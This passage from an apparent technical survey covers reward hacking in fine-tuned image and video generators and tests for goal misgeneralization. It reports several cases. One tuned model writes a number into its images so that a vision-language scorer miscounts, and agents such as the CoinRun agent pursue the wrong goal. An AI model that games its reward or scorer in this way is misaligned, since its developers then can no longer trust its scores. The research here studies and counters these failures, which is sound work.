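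| Trained on | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned model) | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text on signs | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text on signs | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The models in the second and third rows do about equally well on GenEval, but one of them had lost almost a third of its DeQA score, which someone looking only at GenEval would miss.

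### Different seeds give the same picture

In the PickScore run without the penalty, different seeds gave nearly identical images in a single style, even though both of the other scores in the table went up. Liu and colleagues suggest that the quality scores stayed high because they overlap with PickScore. These scores are also computed one image at a time, so they can't measure a loss of variety.

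The simplest check is to generate images at every checkpoint from the same prompts and seeds and compare them side by side. For a more formal measurement, Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore or HPSv2 by backpropagating through the reward, then generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts. They used a standard vision network to extract features from each image and compared these in several ways with features from the untuned model's images.

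FID, the distance used earlier to compare generated and real images, rises if variety shrinks, but it also rises if the whole set merely changes style. Recall is the share of the untuned model's images that lie close to some image from the tuned model. A change of style can lower this too. Jena and colleagues therefore added a "spectral distance", which compares only how spread out the two sets are:

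$$D = \sum_i \left(\lambda_i^{\text{tuned}} - \lambda_i^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the features along the $i$-th main direction of the set. Suppose the untuned model's images have variances of 4 and 1 along two directions. If tuning turns every image into a watercolor but the variances stay at 4 and 1, the distance is zero. If the variances shrink to 0.5 and 0.1, the distance is $3.5^2 + 0.9^2 = 13.06$.

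Tuning without any restraint gave the highest rewards and lost the most variety. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", the tuned model's images no longer varied in pose and background as the untuned model's did. Adding a KL penalty, or shrinking the added LoRA weights after training, restored variety but lowered the reward somewhat. Shrinking the weights tended to give the better trade-off after training on PickScore, and the KL penalty tended to do so after training on HPSv2. On models trained on PickScore, shrinking the weights gave competitive FID but low recall, so a developer who relied on FID alone could have overestimated how much variety it preserved.

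### Faults that people see and the scores miss

With every reward Hong and colleagues used, Janus-Pro drew deformed things, such as bent tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why no reward discouraged this, they collected 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair came from the same prompt, and people had judged one sound and the other deformed. A tie counts as half in the last column.

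| Scorer | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Deformed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, 53% is indistinguishable from chance. The aesthetic score did worse than 50%, probably by more than chance would explain. The detector usually gave both images the same score, which makes sense because a bent tennis racket is still recognizable as a tennis racket.

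These results also weaken Flow-GRPO's conclusion that very little reward hacking occurred with the KL penalty. That conclusion was based partly on DeQA staying at 4.01, but DeQA was right about deformed objects only 51% of the time, so a steady score can't rule them out.

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, which scores an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains artifacts. They began with a one-line question and improved it with a program that collected images the model had misjudged, used a language model to diagnose the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best matched human labels. The final version lists faults such as odd lighting and badly blended objects, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. ArtifactReward's 80% result may be slightly inflated, because they developed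 the question using about 200 labeled images of the same kind.

Training can also produce images that fool the scorer. In one of Black and colleagues' experiments, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. For prompts that specified a number of animals, the tuned model learned to write something like the number into the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles, and the vision-language model read the text and reported six. With a different reward, for images that compress badly, the tuned model ended up producing pure noise. The reward kept rising even though the problem was obvious from looking at the images.

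The same researchers also found side effects that are harder to classify. When they rewarded high aesthetic scores, realistic pictures of animals turned into artistic drawings. This was a fairly direct result of the reward, because the aesthetic scorer had learned from human ratings in which the top images were mostly artwork. But when they rewarded images for matching prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", nearly all the images also became cartoonish or artistic, although style was not part of the reward.

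Black and colleagues offer two explanations for the cartoons. Animals doing human activities may appear more often in cartoons than in photographs, in which case the image model was drawing on a sensible association. Or the vision-language model may recognize cartoons more easily, which would mean the image model was exploiting its scorer. One could test this by adding "a photograph of" to the prompt. If the cartoons persist, tuning has made the model worse at following its condition. Jena and colleagues saw a similar problem in their own tuned models, which often produced cartoonish, dreamy images even when the prompt contained the word "photo".

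### Variety shrinks even when the reward is right

Better reward models would catch more deformed rackets, but they wouldn't stop images from different seeds from becoming more alike. Suppose a model draws a prompt in three styles, and the reward model measures perfectly how much people like each one. In the ideal tuned model, each style's share is its original share multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%.

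| | Reward | Before tuning | After tuning, $\beta=1$ | After tuning, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 1.0 | 50% | 42% | 1.5% |
| Style B | 1.2 | 30% | 31% | 6.8% |
| Style C | 1.5 | 20% | 28% | 92% |
| Chance that four images all share a style | | 7% | 5% | 70% |

With $\beta=1$, the mix becomes slightly more even, because the best-liked style was also the rarest. With $\beta=0.1$, style A almost disappears, although people liked it two-thirds as much as style C. This happens even though the reward model is accurate in this example, because the objective rewards each image separately. Replacing an image in style A with one in style C therefore always increases the reward, however many images in style C the model already produces.

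Jena and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring image for each prompt, unless several images tie. They call this "the inevitability of reward hacking", but the proof also applies to a reward that matches human judgment perfectly, so "loss of variety" would be a better name. The result describes the end point of unlimited training with a network of unlimited capacity. Real training usually stops well before that point, though their images show that it can get close.

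Linus Lee, who builds and writes about AI tools, has made the related point that liking detail in one image is not the same as wanting it in every image. Suppose 60% of raters choose the more detailed of two pictures. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. If the untuned model draws detailed and sparse pictures equally often, tuning with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of a detailed one by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The tuned model then draws detailed pictures 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the sparse one. Each rater answered honestly about a single pair, but was never asked what mix of pictures the model should produce.

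When the outputs are predictions, losing variety also means losing calibration, the match between how often a model generates an outcome and how often it happens. In the earlier example, a video model shows a ball falling to the left 70% of the time, as in reality. If raters find the leftward clips slightly more attractive, so that those clips earn 0.2 more reward, tuning with $\beta=0.1$ raises their share to about 95%. The videos may look better, but the model is now as overconfident as the second model in that example.

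### Remedies

**The KL penalty** has the best published numbers, from Liu and colleagues' comparison. They adjusted its strength so the divergence from the untuned model stayed small and nearly constant during training, but they still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that the penalty mostly slowed training, and that models trained with and without it showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' claim that the penalty does more than early stopping would. Theory at least partly supports Liu and colleagues. The ideal solution to the penalized objective is the distribution closest to the untuned model among all those with the same average reward, whereas training without the penalty may move the model further than necessary. Liu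 and colleagues' two GenEval runs, which had the same reward but very different DeQA scores, fit this well. But when the reward itself encourages a fault, such as missing backgrounds, the closest model can still have it, so Liang and colleagues may be right about faults of that kind.

Choosing the strength also takes a lot of computation, and a setting that works for one model may not suit another. Jena and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 50, and each run took 32 hours of processor time on high-end chips. Stable Diffusion XL gave good images at 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at 0.1.

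**Early stopping** needs no extra training. Black and colleagues looked through the checkpoints for each method and used the last one before the images deteriorated. This is sensible, but someone has to notice the deterioration, which may start at different times for different prompts. The model also misses whatever it would have learned from further training. Liang and colleagues still recommend early stopping as a safeguard alongside other remedies.

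**Using several rewards** works best when each covers something the others miss. When Liang and colleagues trained only on GenEval, the model drew the right objects but often left out the background. Adding HPS brought back richer scenes. They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, HPS and CLIP together. It scored 0.92 on GenEval, a fairly small drop from the 0.98 it reached when GenEval was the only reward. They acknowledge that combining rewards only delays reward hacking, and that the model can still come to rely on shortcuts if it trains long enough.

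Hong and colleagues' results on the large version of Janus-Pro suggest that it matters which reward one adds. These are GPT-4o's grades on WISE.

| Reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and the detector | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.59 |

ArtifactReward improved realism the most, presumably because it measures the fault that the other two don't. It also lowered the aesthetic grade, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color. But ArtifactReward still scored the deformed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so a model trained on it for long enough might learn to exploit those errors too.

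Ba and colleagues think that a weighted sum of rewards can't prevent reward hacking, because some prompts allow much higher scores than others. Ordinary training keeps rewarding higher scores even after the images for a prompt are as good as they can be, when the model can only score higher by exploiting the scorer. Their method sets a separate target for each prompt. Before training, the model generates a batch of candidate images, and the method discards any candidate that another matches or beats on every score and beats on at least one. Training then moves weaker images towards the scores of the remaining candidates.

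They also expect less accurate reward models to be easier to exploit. CLIP predicted 60% of human choices in their tests, compared with 88% for the best model. GPT-4o therefore monitors training for early signs of collapse, removes the weak reward responsible and restores an earlier checkpoint. People preferred the resulting images in almost 80% of comparisons, though such comparisons can't reveal a loss of variety.

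**Flatter reward models** are a remedy for methods that backpropagate through the reward. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. Their method replaces the reward with the lowest reward among slightly altered versions of the image:

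$$\tilde r(x,c) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta,c)$$

Suppose one image scores 1.0, but a barely visible change $\delta$ lowers its score to 0.3, while another image scores 0.9 and never falls below 0.85 under changes that small. The first image ranks higher under the ordinary reward, but the second ranks higher under the flattened reward. In practice, the program finds the change by taking a single step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. The full method also makes a similar small change to the generator's weights. The reward model does not need retraining.

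Kim and Sim tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward. An existing method, AlignProp, raised the HPSv2.1 score from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, the usual warning sign of reward hacking. With flattening, the scores rose to 32.0 and 21.53. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, gains in PickScore were tiny. Kim and Sim also found that PickScore tended to fall during a training run as the reward became more sensitive to small changes (a correlation of −0.80). This correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will be correlated.

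They acknowledge that they judged the results mainly with other reward models, with a small check by 17 people. Flattening removes rewards that depend on a precise arrangement of pixels, but it would probably not remove a reward model's bias toward saturated color, because that bias survives small changes to the image.

**Letting the untuned model start the picture** is aimed at variety. Jena and colleagues' method uses the untuned model for the early denoising steps, which settle the pose and layout, and gradually hands over to the tuned model for the later steps, which add the detail:

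$$\tilde\epsilon = \gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{ref}} + (1-\gamma(t))\,\epsilon_{\text{tuned}}$$

The weight $\gamma(t)$ falls from 1 at the start of generation to 0 at the end, and the developer can change this schedule without retraining. The method gave a better balance between reward and variety than the KL penalty or shrinking the weights, though the advantage was smaller for models trained on HPSv2. In the grid comparison described earlier, people preferred its results to those of the fully tuned model for both variety and quality. The method suits rewards that mainly change style. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and tuning has taught the model to draw four instead of three, starting with the untuned model's layout may bring back the mistake.

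A developer who knows what mix of outputs they want can also reward that mix directly, by scoring images in batches instead of one at a time. Hong and colleagues mention earlier research that did this with a reward for equal representation of groups. For the three styles above, the reward could be high for every batch that contains all three, so an extra picture in style C would no longer count for more than the only one in style A.

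## Testing for misgeneralization

Reward hacking starts with a flawed reward, but a model can also go wrong when its training signal is correct. Several rules may fit the training data equally well, and the model may learn one its developers didn't intend. Under conditions like those in training, the rules produce the same behavior, so nobody can tell from that behavior which one the model learned.

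### The idea in reinforcement learning

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still dodged skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Getting stuck or dying would have been a failure of capability instead.

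The reward was correct throughout, giving the agent 10 points for the coin and nothing for reaching the wall. But a policy of getting the coin and a policy of running to the end earned the same points on every training level, so training did not favor either.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to any learning system, whether or not it represents a goal internally. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the model's behavior in the new setting fits some other goal better than the intended one, and the model could have done the intended task. Provisionally, they consider a model capable of the task if a better prompt or a little tuning would get it to do the task.

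In one of their examples, an agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they paired it with a bot that took a wrong order, it followed that bot just as capably and lost more and more points. When they flipped its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as an ordinary failure rather than misgeneralization. In another example, which involves no reinforcement learning, they gave a language model ten worked examples of evaluating expressions, each with two unknown variables whose values it had to ask for. The model then asked "What's 6?" when given "6 + 2", which has no unknown variables.

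### A criterion for models with no evident goal

A video model that continues a first frame has no goal, but it can still misgeneralize by following the wrong feature of its condition. Let $f(c)$ be the output that the intended feature of condition $c$ calls for, and $g(c)$ the output that a rival feature calls for. In training, $f(c)$ and $g(c)$ are nearly always the same because the two features occur together. The model misgeneralizes if its output is coherent and matches $g(c)$ on conditions where $f(c)$ and $g(c)$ differ. If the output is incoherent, or wrong in ways unrelated to $g$, the model is unable to do the task.

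Errors are evidence that a model has learned $g$ if they match $g$ more often than chance would predict. Suppose that in training all red things are balls, all blue things are squares, all green things are triangles and all yellow things are stars. The model is then given frames with a blue ball and sometimes draws the wrong shape in the next frame. If it is just bad at shapes, about a third of its errors should be squares, but if 95% of them are squares, it is using color to choose the shape.

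Shah and colleagues' requirement of competence applies here too. A model that can never draw a blue ball hasn't misgeneralized when it fails to draw one. The image models that drew a tiger for "as fierce as a tiger" plausibly did misgeneralize, since captions mostly name things in the picture and the same models can easily draw a coach without a tiger. But nobody has checked this against the captions they trained on.

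The training loss can't prevent misgeneralization on conditions that never occur. The total loss is an average over conditions:

$$L = \sum_c p_{\text{data}}(c)\,L(c)$$

Here $L(c)$ is the model's error on condition $c$. If the data contain no blue balls, $p_{\text{data}}(c)$ is zero for any condition $c$ that includes one, so the model's output for that condition doesn't affect the loss. The data also don't define a correct output, because $p(x|c)$ is the joint probability of $x$ and $c$ divided by the probability of $c$, and both are zero.

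### Separating the features

To test for misgeneralization, a tester finds two features that coincide in training, builds conditions in which they conflict, generates many outputs and counts how many follow each feature. The tester also needs control conditions in which the features agree, to check that the model can produce a good output at all.

| Output when the features conflict | Output when they agree | Likely explanation |
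|---|---|---|
| Coherent, follows the intended feature | Good | The model generalizes as intended |
| Coherent, follows the rival feature | Good | Misgeneralization |
| Incoherent, or wrong in unrelated ways | Good | Inability on the new conditions |
| Bad | Bad | Inability in general |

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it was following color rather than shape. With that many trials, the true figure is probably between 83% and 95%.

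### Balls, squares and speeds

The most thorough test for video is Kang, Yue and colleagues' *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). Real footage has too many features to control, so they simulated clips of simple colored shapes. They trained diffusion models from scratch on up to three million clips for the basic tests and up to six million for a later one. In the basic tests, the model received three frames, enough to work out how fast a ball is moving, and generated the rest. A program then measured the ball's speed in the generated frames.

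For a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters had an average error of 0.012 inside the training range, which is nearly perfect because the measuring program's own error was 0.010. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A smaller model's error there was 0.433 after training on 30,000 clips, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after three million. Results were similar for colliding balls and falling balls.

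A large error outside the training range could simply mean that the model can't do the task, so the direction of the errors is more informative. Kang and colleagues trained a model only on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4). When they then showed it a ball of medium speed, the ball in its output tended to speed up or slow down towards the speeds in the training data. When the gap between the two training ranges was narrower, the model mostly got the speed right.

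In another experiment, they trained the model on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4 and tested it on slower ones. When the training set also included mirrored clips, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned around and moved left. They explain this by saying that the model imitates the most similar training example instead of applying a rule, which they call "case-based" generalization. "Most similar" can't just mean closest in velocity, because a ball moving right at 1 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5.

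Kang and colleagues' cleanest evidence comes from pairing features. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it frames with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the blue ball turned into a square immediately after the given frames, and the red square turned into a ball. This meets the criterion well because the output was a coherent video of a moving shape, color predicted the error every time, and shapes stayed consistent in familiar cases. They ran the same kind of test on every pair drawn from four features.

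| Features paired in training | Feature the model kept | Feature it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Color and shape | Color | Shape |
| Size and shape | Size | Shape |
| Speed and shape | Speed | Shape |
| Color and size | Color | Size |
| Color and speed | Color | Speed |
| Size and speed | Size | Speed |

The models therefore relied on color most, then size, then speed, then shape. Kang and colleagues suggest that this order may be why video generators often fail to preserve shapes. One possible reason for the order is the number of pixels each change affects. Changing an object's color alters all of its pixels, while replacing a square with a ball that just fits inside it alters only about 21% of them. If so, the order could depend on the values Kang and colleagues chose, and a difference between two similar shades of red might matter less than a large difference in size. They also report that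 the models could recombine some pairs of attributes, such as color and size, to a degree.

New combinations of familiar objects were much easier for the video models than new speeds. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which eight types of object, such as jars, bars and balls, fall and collide. Each clip contained four of the eight types, and they kept ten of the 70 possible combinations out of training. People judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

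| Combinations in training | Model | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Large | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | Large | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | Large | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | Smaller | 3% | 24% |

They conclude that developers should add more varied combinations, not just more videos. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it, because each combination came with another 100,000 videos, so variety and quantity increased together.

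Some of the remaining errors weren't misgeneralization. In one clip, whether a ball fit through a gap depended on a difference of about a pixel. The model produced a plausible video with the wrong outcome because the picture didn't contain enough information, not because the model relied on a rival feature.

### Planetary orbits

The videos above show what a model does, but two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, which are ellipses. Newton later derived those orbits from a force that depends on the masses and the distance between them:

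$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network trained on orbits had learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets' coordinates. Its predictions of the next position in new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

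To find out how the model made these predictions, they gave it a new task with little training data. A model that already worked with masses and distances should learn to predict forces from a few examples. They gave this one 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then tuned it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

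This is good evidence that the network hadn't learned Newton's law, but it doesn't identify what the network had learned instead. Vafa and colleagues describe a collection of task-specific shortcuts. They came closer to identifying a rival feature in networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When tuned to reconstruct the whole board, these networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had apparently kept the information about the board that they needed to predict moves and lost some of the rest.

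Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, identified a rule that the network probably learned for the orbits in place of Newton's laws. They attribute part of the failure to Vafa and colleagues' division of each coordinate into 7,000 bins, whose order the network had to learn. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then tested how accurately a linear formula could recover various quantities from the network's internal activity.

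| Past positions available | Force, $R^2$ | Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

The same kind of data therefore produced something like Kepler's method in one network and something like Newton's in the other. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity and acceleration under gravity, but too few to fit an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues would object that being able to read a quantity from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Repeating their force experiment on both networks would be a stronger test.

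### Impossible images

A model can also produce something impossible without following a rival feature. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) describes a diffusion model trained on pictures with three columns. A triangle could appear in the left column, a square in the middle and a pentagon on the right, each with probability one half. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but a small fraction of the generated pictures did.

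They trace such images to interpolation between modes, which are clusters of similar training examples. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on single numbers instead of images. The numbers were clustered around 1, 2 and 3, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some of the 100 million samples they drew from the trained model fell between neighboring clusters, where there was almost no training data.

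The explanation lies in the push that denoising gives each sample towards more probable values. Near the end of denoising, the correct push is approximately

$$s(x) = \frac{\mu - x}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the center of the nearest cluster. Just below 1.5, the nearest center is 1, so the push is $-0.5/0.0025 = -200$. Just above 1.5, it is $+200$. The correct push switches between these values over a distance of about 0.02. A neural network tends to learn a smoother curve, so samples near 1.5 get too weak a push and some of them stay there. The problem became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps and clusters that were further apart.

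Aithal and colleagues think the same process explains hands with too many fingers, and a model they trained on 5,000 pictures of hands did draw some hands like this. The connection is less direct here, because averaging the pixels of two hands would give a faint extra finger, whereas these models draw a solid one. Any interpolation therefore probably happens in the network's internal representation of the picture.

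None of this is misgeneralization by the criterion above, because the model had no condition to follow incorrectly. It approximated the training distribution inaccurately, and detecting that takes a different check. Samples between clusters fluctuated more during the last denoising steps, so the researchers discarded samples that fluctuated a lot. This removed over 95% of the impossible samples in their artificial datasets and kept 96% of the others. The check probably wouldn't catch Kang and colleagues' blue squares, which are ordinary pictures by the standards of the training data.

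### Physics benchmarks for real video

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduces Physics-IQ, a test that uses film of 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets. The researchers performed each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles. A model usually receives text and one frame, then generates the next five seconds. Motamed and colleagues argue that learning physics from video alone is very hard because the model can't intervene to distinguish causes from correlations.

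The benchmark has since needed corrections. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked 198 of the videos and found unclear prompts for 69 of them. In 59, the score also picked up movements unrelated to the physics. One prompt falsely described a paintbrush turning on a rotating platform, when only the brush was moving. They rewrote the prompts to describe the setup but not the outcome, as exam questions do. Otherwise, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, an apple in the video may fall only because the prompt mentioned a falling apple.

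Their new score for experiment $n$ is

$$s_n = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1,\frac{r_{\text{MSE}}}{v_{\text{MSE}}}\right) + \sum_{M}\min\left(1,\frac{v_M}{r_M}\right)\right]$$

Here $v$ compares the generated video with the first real take, and $r$ compares the second real take with the first. MSE is the average squared difference between pixels. The three measures $M$ show how well the movement overlaps in place, in place and time, and in place and amount. If the two real takes overlap by 0.8 and the generated video overlaps with the first take by 0.4, the model scores 50% on that measure. A total of 100% would mean that the model matches reality as well as a repeat of the experiment does.

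The corrections changed the ranking of six models. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because clearer prompts stopped it from moving the camera, so its earlier low score had little to do with physics.

O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2026), in *K2V*, give recent scores on the corrected version.

| System | Physics-IQ Verified score |
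|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Super with Physis-Lang | 48.2 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| FLUX 3 (large) | 51.1 |
| FLUX 3 (large) or Odyssey 3 Pro, best of eight videos | 54.7 |
| Wan2.2-14B with K2V | 55.0 |

NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that Cosmos3-Super scores 43.8 on the original version, or 48.9 when a reward model picks the best of several videos. The two versions calculate scores differently, so their results shouldn't be compared directly.

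K2V uses Wan2.2 without further training. A language model predicts what should happen, an image editor draws a few key moments, and Wan2.2 fills in the frames between them. O'Mahony and colleagues chose this design because they think video models are better at connecting two given states than at inferring where a scene will go. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that models can handle small gaps in the training data but not conditions outside its range. It also suggests that Wan2.2 can render many of the right motions but often doesn't produce them on its own.

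A low score still doesn't distinguish misgeneralization from inability, because the benchmark measures how far a video is from reality, not which feature the model followed. It also compares a single video with a single recording, which can favor overconfident models, as with the ball and the peg. Models can also score higher when they use fewer denoising steps, and *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) tests whether their predictions improve or the score is responding to how spread out the samples are. It also notes that in 14 of the 66 center-view pairs in the released data, the second take is an exact copy of the first, so the difference meant to represent natural variation is zero for those experiments.

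The benchmark's failures can still suggest features to separate. Rädsch and colleagues gave Wan 2.2 a picture of a rubber duck on a table and a prompt that described the duck as stationary. In the generated video, a hand came in and touched the duck. No hand touched it when the prompt specified that the scene contained only the described setup and actions, so the model was capable of generating the scene without the hand. When O'Mahony and colleagues gave Wan 2.2 two identical frames five seconds apart, it also generated movement between them. Perhaps "this is a video" and "something happens" nearly always coincide in the training data. A tester could check by generating continuations of many still scenes and comparing them with real footage in which nothing happens.

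### Tasks that Veo 3 wasn't trained for

The best evidence that video models generalize well comes from Wiedemer, Li and colleagues' *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). They gave Google's Veo 3 an image and a text prompt, and checked whether the resulting video solved a visual problem. They analyzed 18,384 videos across 62 tasks judged by eye and seven scored quantitatively. Veo 3 could outline objects, sort numbers, remove objects from a pile in a sensible order, and show how air resistance affects falling things, all without being trained specifically for these tasks.

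In one task, a red circle had to slide through a maze without crossing walls. On 5×5 grids, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes within ten attempts, while Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, solved 14%. If all the mazes were equally hard, 78% in ten attempts would mean about one attempt in seven succeeded. On edge detection, Veo 3's best of ten attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for a specialized program.

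A language model rewrites prompts before they reach Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the language model probably solved some tasks itself, such as Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture, which makes it more likely that Veo solved them.

Later researchers have mostly built on these results. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) cites work in which video models outlined organs in CT scans and forecast later phases of a scan. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits Veo 3 with generating video of a basketball bouncing down stairs with realistic gravity, momentum and deformation. A more skeptical survey, *World Models* (2026), concludes that such models learn regularities correlated with physics but don't enforce physical laws.

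Three of the five researchers who created Physics-IQ also worked on the Veo 3 study, so the two groups of results don't come from rival research teams. But each group can be interpreted in different ways in light of the other.

Wiedemer and colleagues distinguish performance from competence and treat any measured score as a lower bound on what a model can do, since another prompt might work better. The choice of prompt changed Veo 3's success rate on one symmetry task by 64 percentage points. On this view, a low Physics-IQ score may reflect a poor prompt, and Rädsch and colleagues' better prompts raised the scores of five of the six models. One could also argue that Kang and colleagues' models were tiny and trained only on a few moving shapes, so they could not have learned how shapes usually behave.

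Someone persuaded by Kang and colleagues would reply that Veo's training data are so broad that few tasks are really outside them. Case-based imitation works well on new combinations of familiar things, as the fall in abnormal videos from 67% to 10% illustrates. Outsiders can't check how new the Veo tasks were, because Google hasn't published the training data. A weakness of the lower-bound argument is that it lets people blame any failure on the prompt.

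Both readings could be right, since misgeneralization requires competence. Veo 3's successes are strong evidence that video models are not simply incapable, but they don't establish which features the model relies on when features conflict. On visual puzzles that required applying a reflection or rotation to a new object, Veo 3 did worse than the 33% expected from guessing, and Wiedemer and colleagues infer a systematic bias. The next step would be to find out which wrong answers it chose most often and what they had in common.

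This matters more as models improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that measures which normally improve generalization can make goal misgeneralization worse, because a more capable agent pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Similarly, when a video model shows a wrong outcome, sharper and smoother video would make viewers more likely to believe it and a robot that plans with the model more likely to act on it.

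### When the training data support both readings

Calling a feature "wrong" assumes that somebody has specified the right one. Langosco and colleagues write that their agent's preference for the yellow gem is misgeneralization *if* the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. Every target in training was both yellow and a line, so the training data don't show which feature was intended. Similarly, training on red balls and blue squares doesn't establish whether a blue ball should stay a ball. People call the change of shape an error because they know that real objects keep their shape and assume that the model is supposed to depict real objects.

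A written specification settles such cases if it covers the condition. If it doesn't, a tester can still report the measurement alone, for example that the model followed color rather than shape in all 1,400 conflicts. The developer can then decide whether that is acceptable and add the decision to the specification.

Misgeneralization is easier to identify when the training data contains the correct answer. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It earned points for apples but never for shields. After training on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples once the monsters were gone, even though the reward favored apples. The equivalent for a generator would be a dataset with a few blue balls that stay balls. A model that still turned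 blue balls into squares would then be wrong by the standard of its own training data.

The orbits are harder to judge, because Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse is valid for planets. Liu and colleagues' network given 100 past positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one given two, since fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise, so it is the better model for forecasting ordinary planets. Liu and colleagues speculate that the two-position network, which is force-based, would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. A spacecraft that fires its engine, for instance, leaves its ellipse, so which network has learned the right thing depends on whether the specification includes spacecraft.

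*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a bad specification and misgeneralization can also occur together. For example, a video model tuned on a flawed reward for realistic motion might learn something that matches neither the reward nor the developer's intention, in which case changing the reward would fix only part of the problem.

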